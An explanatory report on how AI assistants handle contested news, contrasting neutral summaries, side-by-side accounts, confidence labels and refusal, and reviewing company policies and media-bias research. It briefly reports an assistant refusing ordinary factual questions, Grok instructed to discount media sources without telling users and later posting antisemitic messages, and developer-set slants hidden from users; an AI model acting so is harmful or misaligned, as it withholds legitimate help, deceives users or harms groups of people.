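# Should AI assistants present contested news by laying out multiple slants?

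## What are the ways an assistant can answer a question about contested news?

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, that answer questions in ordinary language. People increasingly ask them about the news. Some of that news is contested, meaning that politically opposed groups disagree about the facts, what they mean, or what to do next.

A search engine answers a question about contested news with a list of sources, and the reader picks among them. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary of research at the UK government's AI Security Institute, contrasts that list with the chatbot's "single, fluent answer". AI companies write rules about what form that answer should take. Broadly, an assistant can write one neutral account, present the rival accounts side by side, state how certain each claim is, or decline to answer. Which of these makes sense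 depends largely on what people disagree about.

### Four layers of dispute

Most contested stories contain several disagreements at once. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton audit, 160 ChatGPT users put questions to the chatbot just before the 2026 US midterm elections. One question was "How have the tariffs affected the country?" The tariff rates are on record. Economists can measure how much the tariffs raised prices, with varying certainty, but no one can measure whether more factory jobs are worth the higher prices.

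In an invented example, the city of Eastbrook cuts its police budget by 8%, from $150 million to $138 million, and spends the $12 million on teams that answer mental-health emergencies. Over the next year, reported burglaries rise by 12%, from 2,500 to 2,800. Burglary also rises by an average of 9% in neighbouring cities that didn't change their police budgets. Opponents of the cut blame it for the rise, while supporters point to the regional trend, and some add that Eastbrook's new online form has made burglaries easier to report. A resident asks an assistant whether the police cut caused the rise in crime.

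Some of this is settled fact. Both camps accept that the budget fell and reported burglaries rose, and anyone can check the city's figures.

The dispute about the online form is factual, meaning that evidence could settle it, even if it hasn't yet. Suppose that insurance claims for burglary, which don't go through the city's form, rose by 11%. A determined supporter of the cut could still argue that more residents may have bought insurance that year, but the better evidence would clearly favor a real increase in burglaries.

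Whether the cut caused the increase is also a factual dispute, but it is unresolved. If burglaries in Eastbrook would otherwise have risen at the same rate as in neighbouring cities, the cut accounts for three of the twelve percentage points, or about 75 of the 300 extra burglaries. That assumption is very uncertain because cities differ. One year is also a short time, and a count of 2,500 burglaries can change by 75 through chance alone.

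A value dispute is a disagreement about what is good, fair or important, and evidence alone cannot settle it. Even if a perfect study showed that the cut caused exactly 75 burglaries, Eastbrook's residents could all accept the number and still disagree about whether the crisis teams are worth it. Evidence would still help them, for instance by showing how many emergencies the teams handle.

People arguing about politics usually mix these layers. "The cut was a failure" combines a claim about burglary with a standard for failure, and the speaker may not notice that it does both. People can also disagree about which layer a claim belongs to. A firm opponent of the cut, for example, may regard the causal question as settled. Claims can change layers over time, since five more years of figures might settle what caused the rise, but no amount of data will settle how much the crisis teams are worth.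 An assistant can therefore go wrong before it writes anything, for example by treating the online-form theory as a toss-up, or by treating the choice between patrols and crisis teams as a problem with a correct solution.

### Four designs for one question

A neutral summary is one account in the assistant's own plain wording that aims to favour no side. For the Eastbrook resident it might run:

> Eastbrook cut its police budget by 8%, and reported burglaries rose by 12% in the following year. Insurance claims rose by about as much, so the increase is probably real. It is unclear whether the cut caused the increase, because burglaries rose by 9% in neighbouring cities that did not cut their police budgets.

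In under a minute of reading, the resident gets the figures, a fair verdict on the online form and an honest "unclear". The answer doesn't explain why the council made the cut, where the money went or why half the city is angry about it. The assistant has also made choices that the resident cannot see. It ends on the neighbouring cities, so the last thing the resident reads is the supporters' best point. Ending on the fact that Eastbrook's rise was a third larger than the rise in those cities would have favoured the opponents instead.

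A single fluent answer may inform people about as well as a page of links when the claims have known answers. AISI had 2,858 participants in the UK research political issues such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. Belief in true claims rose and belief in false ones fell, by almost the same amount with either tool. The experiment did not test open causal questions or clashes of values, which have no agreed answers to score people against.

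A side-by-side answer gives each side's account separately, in terms that side would accept:

> Opponents of the cut say that it took officers off the streets and that burglars took advantage. Burglaries rose by 12% in a year, faster than in neighbouring cities, and opponents believe a city's first duty is to keep its residents' homes safe. Supporters say that burglary was rising across the region, including in cities that made no cuts, and that Eastbrook's new online form inflated its count. The money now pays for crisis teams, which help people whom armed officers often could not.

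The resident can now see what the dispute is about, including the clash of values that the neutral summary left out. But the answer gives the online-form theory, which is probably wrong, the same tone and standing as the regional trend, which is real. Readers who know nothing else about Eastbrook cannot tell which is which. This leads to false balance, the presentation of two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. The format also has room for only two camps, so it leaves out a resident who wants both the patrols and the crisis teams and would pay higher taxes for them.

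News services already offer something like this to readers. AllSides, an American company, shows articles on the same event side by side from outlets it rates as left, centre and right. Ground News, a Canadian company, gathers many outlets' coverage of a story and shows how it divides among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers. Both services point to articles that newsrooms published. An assistant would normally write both accounts itself, so no partisan editor would have approved either one, and testing would be needed to find out whether each side would accept the account written for it.

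A confidence label is a word, number or mark that shows how likely a claim is to be true or how reliable its source is. With labels, the answer turns into a list of claims:

> It is certain that the police budget fell by 8% and that reported burglaries rose by 12%. It is likely (about 90%) that more burglaries took place, rather than that more people reported them. It is uncertain (about 50%) whether the cut caused some of the rise, and unlikely (about 10%) that it caused most of it.

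This design separates the first three layers more cleanly than any other. It also shows how much one word can matter, since "some of the rise" and "most of the rise" get very different probabilities, and a campaigner could quote whichever suited. But it leaves out the reasons, so a figure of 50% could mean that researchers have studied Eastbrook closely and are evenly split, or that nobody has studied it. The value dispute is again missing, because "the cut was worth it" is not a claim that has a probability.

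Refusal means declining to answer the question, with or without a pointer to another source:

> I can't help with questions about the effects of political decisions on crime. The city's budget office and police department publish their figures online, and local newspapers have covered the debate.

An assistant that replies this way will not mislead the resident about Eastbrook, but it will not tell them even the facts that no one in the city disputes. The resident still has to do the work they wanted the assistant to do.

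Reticence, which is easy to confuse with refusal, means answering the question while withholding the assistant's own opinion. An assistant could explain the whole Eastbrook affair without saying whether the council was right. ChatGPT seems to behave much like this when people ask it how to vote. In the Princeton audit, the Algorithms+Elections Project used two AI models to judge 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and they classified 2 as outright recommendations of a candidate. The other answers were not necessarily refusals, since they could discuss the candidates at length without recommending one.

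The designs combine. The most obvious repair to the side-by-side answer above is a weight-of-evidence statement, a sentence that tells the reader where the evidence or expert agreement lies:

> The insurance figures suggest that the online form explains little of the rise. The evidence so far does not show whether the budget cut caused it.

With those two sentences added, the resident gets both camps' reasoning and guidance on its factual parts, but the answer is longer and includes a judgement that some supporters of the cut will resent. An assistant could also flag the one doubtful claim in a neutral summary, or report the facts and decline only to say whether the cut was worth it.

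Readers can also ask for whatever the first answer left out. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a survey chapter from the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford, reports that across 45 markets, 42% of people who use chatbots for news ask follow-up questions and 33% ask a chatbot to assess how reliable a source is. Going to the original reporting seems to be about as common. In 27 markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the sources, which is a little under half of the users. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*, a poll of 1,036 US adults, only 20% called it easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. Follow-up questions help only readers who suspect that something is missing, and the Eastbrook resident who reads the neutral summary has no particular reason to ask about crisis teams.

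### How many people get news this way

A growing minority of Americans get news from chatbots. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from August 2026, in which 15% of US adults said they got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025. Another 20% did so rarely, bringing the share who ever get news this way to 35%. The other 65% never did.

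Six months earlier, Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) had put the figure at 13%. It first asked people whether they use chatbots, then asked the users, yes or no, whether they do so to get news. Growth cannot explain the gap between 13% in February and 35% in August, because 25% had already chosen "rarely" or more in 2025. More likely, people who do something occasionally tick "rarely" when a survey offers it and answer "no" when it doesn't.

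The Reuters Institute found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose worldwide from 7% to 10% in a year, though only 1% of people called AI their main source. Use was higher among people who place themselves very far to the left (16%) or the right (15%), who are the most likely to have already taken a side on a contested story. The British trade publication Press Gazette noted that the institute's data showed no such rise in the UK or the US. The growth Pew found in the US is mostly among people who answered "sometimes" or "rarely", which may be why it doesn't show up in answers to a question about the past week.

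Estimates vary much more for elections. The Algorithms+Elections Project put the share of US adults who have used AI for election information at anywhere from 8% to 40%, "depending on how you ask". The low figure comes from Pew's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), which counted only people who said in mid-October that they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. The high figure comes from a report by the civic group NCoC and the Carter Center.

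Surveys that ask a broader question than Pew's find higher numbers. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue, a figure that includes intentions and AI tools other than chatbots. Only 10% had used it, or planned to, in deciding whom to vote for. The share about doubles again when the question covers politics in general. *Views on AI in elections*, Verasight's poll of 1,000 adults in March 2026, found that about 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves about 44% who do. Many of these people use chatbots for purposes other than studying candidates; 24% of adults check a claim they have seen or heard, and 23% read up on a current issue. The broader figure is arguably more relevant to the design of answers about contested news, because the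 Eastbrook resident, who asks about a budget rather than a ballot, would count in Verasight's poll but not in Pew's.

Questions about chatbots also leave out the most common way people encounter AI-written answers, which is the summary at the top of search results. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes, and 60% told Gottfried and colleagues that they read them. The newsletter Anchor Change argued that these readers will simply think they Googled something. According to the Reuters Institute, Google withholds summaries from searches about breaking news but shows them for searches about the background to a story. A question about what caused a rise in burglaries seems closer to background.

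## What do AI companies and governments ask assistants to do?

The assistant's maker has already written down what a good answer looks like when the Eastbrook resident types a question. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes one long rulebook, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes several overlapping texts. Google, Meta and xAI have published less about how Gemini, Llama and Grok should handle politics. The US government has also had rules since July 2025, but they apply only to AI that federal agencies buy.

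### Which texts apply, and to whom

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) discusses politics in a chapter called "Seek the truth together". The wording discussed here is from October 2025, and OpenAI has revised the document twice since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 revision mainly concerned teenagers, and the August 2026 revision clarified, among other things, how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises. The notes mention no change to the rules on political neutrality. The clarification about premises matters for contested news because a question can contain a disputed claim, as when someone asks why the police cut caused more burglaries.

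OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. Users can switch off the rule on objectivity by asking, and so can developers, the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the approved reply is "No", followed by an argument. OpenAI acknowledges that this user may not know about the developer's instruction. The company is stricter in ChatGPT itself, where it does not let outside customisation introduce biases or omissions that would undermine people's ability to form informed opinions.

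Anthropic's broadest text is Claude's constitution of January 2026, a long statement of the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is narrower and lists six ideal behaviours for political conversations. The most specific instructions are in each model's system prompt, the text it receives at the start of every conversation. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), from the German edition of its documentation, dates from September, and its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), from the Indonesian edition, goes up to 9 November.

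According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, these prompts apply on Claude's website and in its phone apps, but not to the API, which other businesses use to connect their software to Claude. Those businesses may configure Claude to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. A news site's chatbot could therefore run on either company's model and follow few of the rules below.

Neither company promises that its models will always follow its instructions. OpenAI says that its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic calls the system prompt "not a foolproof method".

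### Facts, and evidence that leans one way

The companies agree on how assistants should handle settled facts. OpenAI wants its model to answer factual questions from reliable sources and to avoid "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. Anthropic tells Claude to state "settled facts and broad consensus plainly". An assistant following either rule would summarize Eastbrook's budget and burglary figures neutrally.

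The online-form theory is a harder case because the insurance figures count against it but don't quite disprove it. For topics with several perspectives, OpenAI asks for the strongest arguments for each position, with attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". The result would be a side-by-side answer that gives the positions unequal space. But acceptance and evidence can conflict. If half of Eastbrook believes that the form inflated the count, the theory would get half of the answer based on acceptance but only about a sentence based on evidence. OpenAI does not rank the two measures or specify whether acceptance means acceptance by experts or by the public.

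The amount of space given to each theory is also a poor signal of its support. A reader who sees four sentences for one theory and two for another can't tell that the difference reflects the evidence. A weight-of-evidence statement would make this explicit, and OpenAI comes close to endorsing one when it allows the model to explain that some theories have no supporting evidence. However, that permission appears in the passage on questions with no valid opposing view, and the online-form theory has some support, though not much.

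Under Anthropic's November 2025 list, Claude should try to represent multiple perspectives "where there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus", which implies a single account where consensus exists. This is workable for climate change, where scientific bodies have stated a consensus, but less so for local news, since no panel of criminologists has stated one on Eastbrook's online form.

Anthropic's constitution handles the case better. It compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people across political divides and keeps personal opinions out of the work. It limits that reticence mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if some people won't like it, and the constitution warns against false balance. On that reading, Claude should tell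 the Eastbrook resident that the form probably explains little of the rise.

Both companies illustrate their rules with easy cases, though. Anthropic's constitution contrasts the roundness of the Earth with the ethics of abortion, and OpenAI contrasts a flat Earth with euthanasia. Most contested news falls between these extremes, so the model has to decide how clear the evidence must be to treat a question as settled.

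### Open questions

OpenAI wants the model to express uncertainty about whether the cut caused the rise. One of the typical reasons for uncertainty it lists, "historical counterfactuals", applies to Eastbrook because nobody can observe how burglary rates would have changed without the cut. But OpenAI asks the model to express uncertainty in conversational words and to avoid percentages unless someone requests them. To follow this guideline, the labelled answer in the previous section would have to replace "about 50%" with wording such as "It is unclear whether the cut caused the increase".

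OpenAI also ranks possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The ranking is sensible for questions like the population of Paraguay, one of the company's examples. It is less helpful when researchers have not established the cause of something, because nobody can yet tell which answers are right, but it is still a reason to avoid confident guesses.

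Claude's prompts contain no rule about percentages, but they do have an important one about recent news. Claude Fable 5.1's reliable knowledge ends in June 2026, and Anthropic tells it to neither confirm nor deny later events that it cannot check with a web search. If Eastbrook's council had voted in August 2026, a resident with search switched off should get older background, a warning that it may be out of date and a suggestion to turn search on. This is reasonable, though it comes close to refusing questions about the newest facts.

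### Values and the assistant's own opinion

On moral questions, OpenAI generally wants its models to give relevant context, such as laws, social norms and varying cultural perspectives, "without taking a stance". It makes an exception for fundamental violations of human rights. If asked whether slavery should be legal, for example, the model should clearly say that slavery is wrong.

The company's sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy has a paragraph for higher taxes (revenue for public services, fairness), a paragraph against (less investment, capital flight), and a closing sentence about balancing revenue, economic effects and values. This side-by-side format handles the value dispute fairly well. But whether higher taxes drive capital abroad is a factual question, and the answer, like the Eastbrook version, omits how strong the evidence is.

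Anthropic also tells Claude to be cautious about sharing opinions on "currently contested political topics" and says it can give "a fair, accurate overview of existing positions" instead. The companies differ on what the model should say about its own opinions. One of OpenAI's approved replies to the affirmative action question begins with the model saying it has no opinions on the matter. Anthropic tells Claude it needn't deny having opinions and can decline to share them, as a professional might.

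Both companies reject refusal as a general policy. OpenAI calls a refusal to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda", arguing that silence endorses the status quo. Anthropic states in its prompts that Claude can discuss virtually any topic "factually and objectively". Both make exceptions for dangerous content, and Anthropic sets some limits on voting advice.

By November 2026, Claude Opus 5 had rules for questions about politicians, candidates, parties and their positions that the September prompt for Fable 5.1 lacked. If a question only asks for information, Anthropic wants Claude to describe the person's background, positions and record, "favorable or not", without arguments from critics or supporters. If it asks for a judgement, Claude should answer fully and then give the strongest arguments on the other side "in a few sentences".

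A resident who asks what Eastbrook's mayor has done about policing would therefore get a neutral summary, and one who asks whether the mayor was right would get something closer to a side-by-side answer. This spares people commentary they didn't ask for but, like the neutral summary, doesn't help readers who don't know what to ask. The rule is also ambiguous. "Did the police cut cause the rise in crime?" names no politician but asks about a politician's policy, so Claude has to decide which rule applies.

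OpenAI's examples conflict on whether an assistant should raise criticism the user didn't ask for. When a user asks what a jirga is (a traditional council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan), the approved answer mentions that some rulings have drawn criticism on human rights grounds. When a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, OpenAI counts an answer that brings up the history of marginalised communities as a violation. One could defend both verdicts, since the user asking about Independence Day wants reassurance. But a model trained on both examples could reasonably learn either to include or to omit unrequested criticism of Eastbrook's crisis teams.

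Some instructions concern the companies themselves. OpenAI counts it as a violation if its model declines to write a critique of OpenAI. The Claude prompts include a notice about June 2026, when Anthropic suspended access to two models to comply with US export controls. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of that month. Anthropic tells Claude to treat the controls like any other political topic, to check for newer information when it can search, and to refer people to Anthropic's own statement. The notice doesn't refer them to the government's account.

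### One-sided requests and one-word answers

People also ask assistants to argue one side for them. Suppose the Eastbrook resident wants a letter to the council arguing that the cut failed. Both companies want their models to write it. OpenAI asks its model to "generally fulfill" requests for perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. One example it approves argues that Stalin was a good leader, after a reminder that his regime killed millions. Anthropic excludes only very extreme positions, such as advocating targeted political violence.

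Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic requires its assistant to frame the piece as the case that others would make and to end its response with "opposing perspectives or empirical disputes", even when Claude agrees with the position. The Eastbrook letter might come with a note that burglaries also rose in neighbouring cities. The note would inform the resident, who may well delete it before sending the letter to the council.

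The companies differ more sharply on short answers. Anthropic lets Claude decline to give a yes-or-no or one-word answer on complex or contested issues and explain why a short answer wouldn't be appropriate. In one OpenAI example, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and the approved reply is to flip an imaginary coin, which lands on "YES". In another, a user asks whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and demands a yes or no. OpenAI approves a plain "Yes" and treats a paragraph about complexity as a violation. The two policies conflict on the debate but not on the nuclear question, where OpenAI sees no real dispute. Anthropic's policy seems better suited to news, because a coin flip is fair to both sides but gives the user no information, and a screenshot of it could be mistaken for a verdict.

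### Google, Meta and xAI

In its published approach to the Gemini app, Google asks Gemini to give a range of views when users ask for its opinion without sharing their own, and to avoid judging users' points of view. This favours presenting views side by side in disputes about values. Google has also restricted Gemini's answers about elections.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and that it wanted Llama to be able to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. Meta's suggested system prompt for developers included an instruction not to refuse political prompts. Llama is free to download, so anyone running a copy can replace that system prompt.

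xAI's published prompts have dealt more with research than with presentation. In July 2025 they told Grok to look for sources representing all parties to a controversy and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, without mentioning this assumption to the user. Another line encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted it that month, after Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. The approach leads to a single account that Grok assembles from opposing sources, and the reader cannot see how far Grok discounted each one.

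OpenAI's and Anthropic's texts distinguish value disputes from factual ones more clearly than any of the three companies' statements do. The distinction matters because an assistant should present both sides on whether the crisis teams are worthwhile, but not on how many burglaries there were.

### The US order on "woke" AI

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It directs agencies to buy only large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate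 its answers to favour ideological dogmas. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the answers unless the user prompts for them or can readily find out about them.

The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an "ideological dogma" but never defines the term. Its examples of failure all show a liberal tilt. They include an image generator that changed the race of historical figures and a chatbot that would not endorse misgendering someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, a hypothetical that OpenAI also uses. The ban on partisan judgements would in principle cover a conservative tilt too, but the order gives vendors no example of one.

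Under the order, a slant the developer did not intend, such as one the model absorbed from its training text, is not an intentionally encoded judgement. A deliberate slant is acceptable if the user can readily learn of it. The order lists ways to comply through disclosure, such as publishing the system prompt, the specification or test results. This is a milder demand than the word "neutrality" suggests, and companies that already publish such documents have done much of what the order requires.

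The order applies only to federal purchasing. It allows exceptions for national security systems, and it makes a vendor pay for removing a model if an agency ends the contract over non-compliance. The White House budget office issued detailed guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The office asks agencies to obtain documentation from vendors, including an acceptable use policy, technical descriptions of the model and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. The guidance doesn't prescribe a format for answers about contested news.

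The order may still affect what ordinary users see, since companies tend to build one underlying model for all their customers. At Anthropic, it more plausibly influenced how much the company talked about neutrality than whether it pursued it. The Decoder, a technology news site, judged that Anthropic's bias tests of November 2025 were probably tied to the administration's rule, citing a line about respecting traditional values. The timing gives this some support, since Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had to defend its neutrality that autumn, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained of "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about the company. But Anthropic presents the line about traditional values as one of the character traits it has used in training since early 2024, and it has reported political bias results since February 2025, five months before the order.

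### Accuracy against equal treatment

Applied to the four layers of the Eastbrook dispute, the most detailed texts favour these designs:

| Layer of dispute | OpenAI | Anthropic | US order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled fact (the budget fell) | Neutral summary | Neutral summary | Accurate answer, format open |
| Evidence leans one way (the online form) | Side by side, with unequal space | Plain statement if the evidence is clear, otherwise several perspectives | Accurate answer, format open |
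| Unresolved cause (did the cut raise burglary?) | Main views, with uncertainty in words | Several perspectives, no verdict | Acknowledge uncertainty |
| Value dispute (was the cut worth it?) | Side by side, no stance | Side by side, no stance | No favoured ideology, format open |

The texts are least consistent when the evidence favours one side, because equal treatment and accuracy then require different answers. Anthropic makes the most careful attempt to reconcile the two. It says Claude should give every side the same willingness, effort and tone, and that its answers should differ "only where the facts differ". That is a sound principle, but the model has to judge where the facts differ, and it will mistake any slant in its judgement for a difference in the facts.

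Equal treatment can also mean either handling opposite requests in the same way or balancing the views within each answer, and a company could do one without the other. Under the Opus 5 rules, a person who asks for a critique of the mayor gets a full critique and a few sentences of defence, and a person who asks for a defence gets the reverse. Claude has treated the two people alike, but each has read a lopsided answer that probably favours what they already thought. OpenAI's rule that views should get attention in proportion to their acceptance and evidence concerns the balance within one answer.

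Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published before the midterm elections, promised "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced responses" on political topics. The system prompt instructs Claude to keep its answers brief and use most of the space for the main answer. An answer that presents views side by side and states where the weight of evidence lies is also hard to keep short, and the prompt doesn't specify what to cut.

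Some of Anthropic's aims conflict more directly with giving a frank verdict. The company wants Claude to describe each side's views in ways that side would "recognize and support", and one trait it trains for is that nobody should be able to identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Supporters of Eastbrook's cut would not recognise their case if Claude conceded, while describing it, that the online form explains little. If Claude mentions the insurance figures anyway, it will sound to them like an opponent of the cut. It could put the figures in a separate sentence after both accounts, but none of these texts specifies where such a finding belongs.

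## How can an answer be slanted when all its facts are correct?

Supporters of Eastbrook's police cut could read an answer that contains no false statement, feel that it is tilted against them, and be right. Slant is a tilt toward one political side through the choice of facts, sources, words or emphasis. It doesn't require any errors, as these two accounts show:

> Eastbrook slashed $12 million from its police budget, and burglaries jumped by 12% over the next year. They rose by only 9% in neighbouring cities that left their police budgets alone.

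> Eastbrook moved 8% of its police budget to teams that answer mental-health emergencies. Burglaries rose across the region over the next year, including in cities that made no such change.

### Facts, sources, words and order

The slant in these two accounts comes mostly from the choice of facts. The first omits where the money went, and the second omits that burglaries rose faster in Eastbrook than elsewhere. Groseclose and Milyo's *A Measure of Media Bias* gives two real examples from March 2002. The New York Times reported that the US tax agency had raised its audit rate for the working poor and lowered it for people earning over $100,000. The Washington Times reported that Congress had set aside $304,000 to restore opera houses in three states. Both reports were accurate, but a liberal is more likely to bring up the audits and a conservative the opera houses. The Washington Times also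 didn't mention that $304,000 is a tiny part of the federal budget. Omissions like these are hard to notice unless the reader already knows the missing facts.

A writer can express a view without stating it by choosing whom to quote. Groseclose and Milyo quote a story from Timothy Crouse's 1973 book about campaign reporters, in which editors reject an article as opinion and tell the reporter to find other people who will make the same points and quote them instead. An assistant can also slant an answer through its choice of sources. If it quotes a criminologist for one side and an angry shopkeeper for the other, the answer will lean even if both quotations are exact.

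Word choice slants an answer when each side has its own word for the same thing, as with "slashed" and "moved". The order of the points can also slant it, as when the earlier neutral summary of Eastbrook ended with what supporters of the cut said.

### Counting a newspaper's phrases

Economists have tried to measure slant in newspapers, and their methods show how hard it is to do. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, measured word choice by comparing newspapers with politicians. Their simplest example is the US federal tax on the assets of people who have died. Its opponents coined the name "death tax", and Republican staff trained members of Congress to use it. The usual name is "estate tax". The figures for 2005 allow a small calculation:

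| Speaker | "Death tax" | "Estate tax" | Share that is "death tax" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans in Congress | 365 uses | 46 uses | 89% |
| Democrats in Congress | 35 uses | 195 uses | 15% |
| Washington Times | 1 use | for every 1.3 uses | 43% |
| Washington Post | 1 use | for every 13.7 uses | 7% |

The two parties are 74 percentage points apart in their word choice. The Washington Times is 28 points above the Democrats, 38% of the way to the Republicans, and The Washington Post is 8 points below the Democrats. This order fits the newspapers' reputations, but it looks odd that the conservative paper is closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. One likely reason is that "estate tax" is also the tax's legal name, so a reporter who uses the official term will sound like a Democrat.

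One phrase is too few, so Gentzkow and Shapiro used 1,000. For each phrase, they fitted a line that relates how often members of Congress used it to how strongly their constituents had voted for George W. Bush. The line has intercept a and slope b, and a steep slope means the phrase is a good clue to the speaker's politics. They then took f, each phrase's share of a newspaper's language, and calculated the newspaper's score as the sum of b × (f − a) over all the phrases, divided by the sum of b². The score estimates how Republican the newspaper's district would be if the newspaper were a member of Congress.

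The scores are noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro scored politicians, the scores had a 0.61 correlation with the politicians' actual ideology. If newspaper scores are equally noisy, about 63% of their variation is noise. The method also confuses slant with subject matter. "Rosa Parks" is on the list of Democratic phrases and "Grand Ole Opry" is on the Republican one. The economists had to drop the Chicago Defender, which had an extreme score largely because it often printed the phrase "African American". The method would also miss the slant in a plainly worded article that omits half the story.

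### Counting the think tanks it cites

Groseclose and Milyo instead measured slant by comparing how often 20 US news outlets cited various think tanks and campaign groups with how often members of Congress cited the same groups in speeches. Suppose there are only two think tanks, and a newspaper cites one twice as often as the other. The researchers would estimate how liberal a politician who cites them in the same ratio tends to be, and give the newspaper that politician's score. They therefore didn't have to judge whether any think tank was left-wing.

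They found that 18 of the 20 outlets were to the left of the average member of Congress. But in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?*, Nyhan (2012) doubts the method's assumption that reporters and politicians cite groups for the same reasons. A reporter may call a liberal think tank because its analysts understand the tax code, while a politician may want an ally. A conservative group that concentrates on lobbying Congress will get more mentions there than in the press, which makes the press look liberal by comparison. A story that balances a Bush administration official with Amnesty International also counts as leaning left, because only Amnesty is on the list of groups.

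The results also depend heavily on individual cases. The American Civil Liberties Union, usually considered liberal, scored almost exactly in the centre, partly because a Republican senator, Mitch McConnell, kept citing its opposition to a campaign finance bill. According to VoxEU, a site where economists discuss research, John Gasper found that the liberal slant essentially disappears without one group, the National Taxpayers Union. Nyhan also compared the think-tank scores with the phrase scores for the six outlets that had both, and found a correlation of 0.36. It rose to 0.94 without the Wall Street Journal and fell to −0.90 without the Washington Times.

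Even a perfect count would need a centre to compare against. Groseclose and Milyo took theirs from Congress in the late 1990s. When they used the Congresses of 1975 to 1994 instead, Fox News's *Special Report* dropped from the fifth most centrist outlet to the fifteenth, although its coverage was the same. Gentzkow and Shapiro avoid this problem by comparing newspapers only with one another, and they say their index has no benchmark of unbiased reporting. This is more defensible, but it means the index can show which of two newspapers leans further right but not whether either is fair.

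### Why complaints are a poor test

Like counting, asking the people involved in a dispute whether the coverage is fair is unreliable. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, a 1985 paper by the Stanford psychologists Vallone, Ross and Lepper, showed why. Their experiment used television news about a 1982 massacre in Beirut, when a Lebanese militia killed hundreds of Palestinian and Lebanese civilians and many people suspected that Israeli forces had allowed it. The 144 students in the experiment included members of pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student associations, according to *Media Bias Seems Greater When You Care About The Issue*, an article on a psychology blog.

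In one experiment, partisans on each side of a conflict saw the same news coverage and rated it as biased against their own side. Researchers call this the hostile media effect. According to the Washington Post's account, pro-Israeli viewers put the negative references to Israel at 57 and the positive ones at 16. The partisans who knew the most about the conflict were the most likely to see bias.

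Vallone and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. First, partisans judged the same content by different standards. Someone who is sure that the facts favour one side will consider an even-handed report unfair. Second, partisans perceived the content differently, and each group noticed more attacks on its own side. The first mechanism is not always irrational, because if the evidence does favour one side, that side is right to object to equal treatment.

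Reporters who cover the Middle East get "a deluge of complaints" whatever they do, according to Scientific American's *Why Is the Media Biased against Us, Not Them?* Complaints from both sides are little evidence of whether coverage is fair, because if both sides complain about fair coverage, both will probably also complain about coverage with a moderate tilt.

Comparing how much each side complains doesn't reliably show which way a report leans, because one side may be more suspicious to begin with. Groseclose and Milyo cite the economist James Hamilton's argument that the media must lean left, because people see more bias the further a report is from their own views, and conservatives see more media bias than liberals do. But conservatives may see more bias partly because conservative politicians talk about it more. The same doubt applies to studies in which readers rate the slant of AI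 models. A company that adjusted its assistant according to the number of complaints would reward whichever side complained more. A specific complaint, such as that an answer left out the insurance figures, is more useful because anyone can check it.

### How assistants pick their sources

An assistant that searches the web makes many of an editor's choices within seconds. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) traced these choices before the US midterm elections. Once a day for 18 days, they asked five AI models one simple question about each of the 35 Senate races, collecting more than 15,750 answers.

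The models differed from the start in what they searched for. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini did roughly the opposite, while Grok searched for everything. The models also cited different sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites, while more than half of Claude's were to news. Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when answering the same question on the same day.

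This isn't slant in itself, because polls as a topic favour neither party, but it shows how much the assistant decides before it starts writing. A voter who asks Claude may learn who is ahead, while one who asks GPT may learn what the candidates promise, partly in the candidates' own words, and neither would know what the other assistant had looked up.

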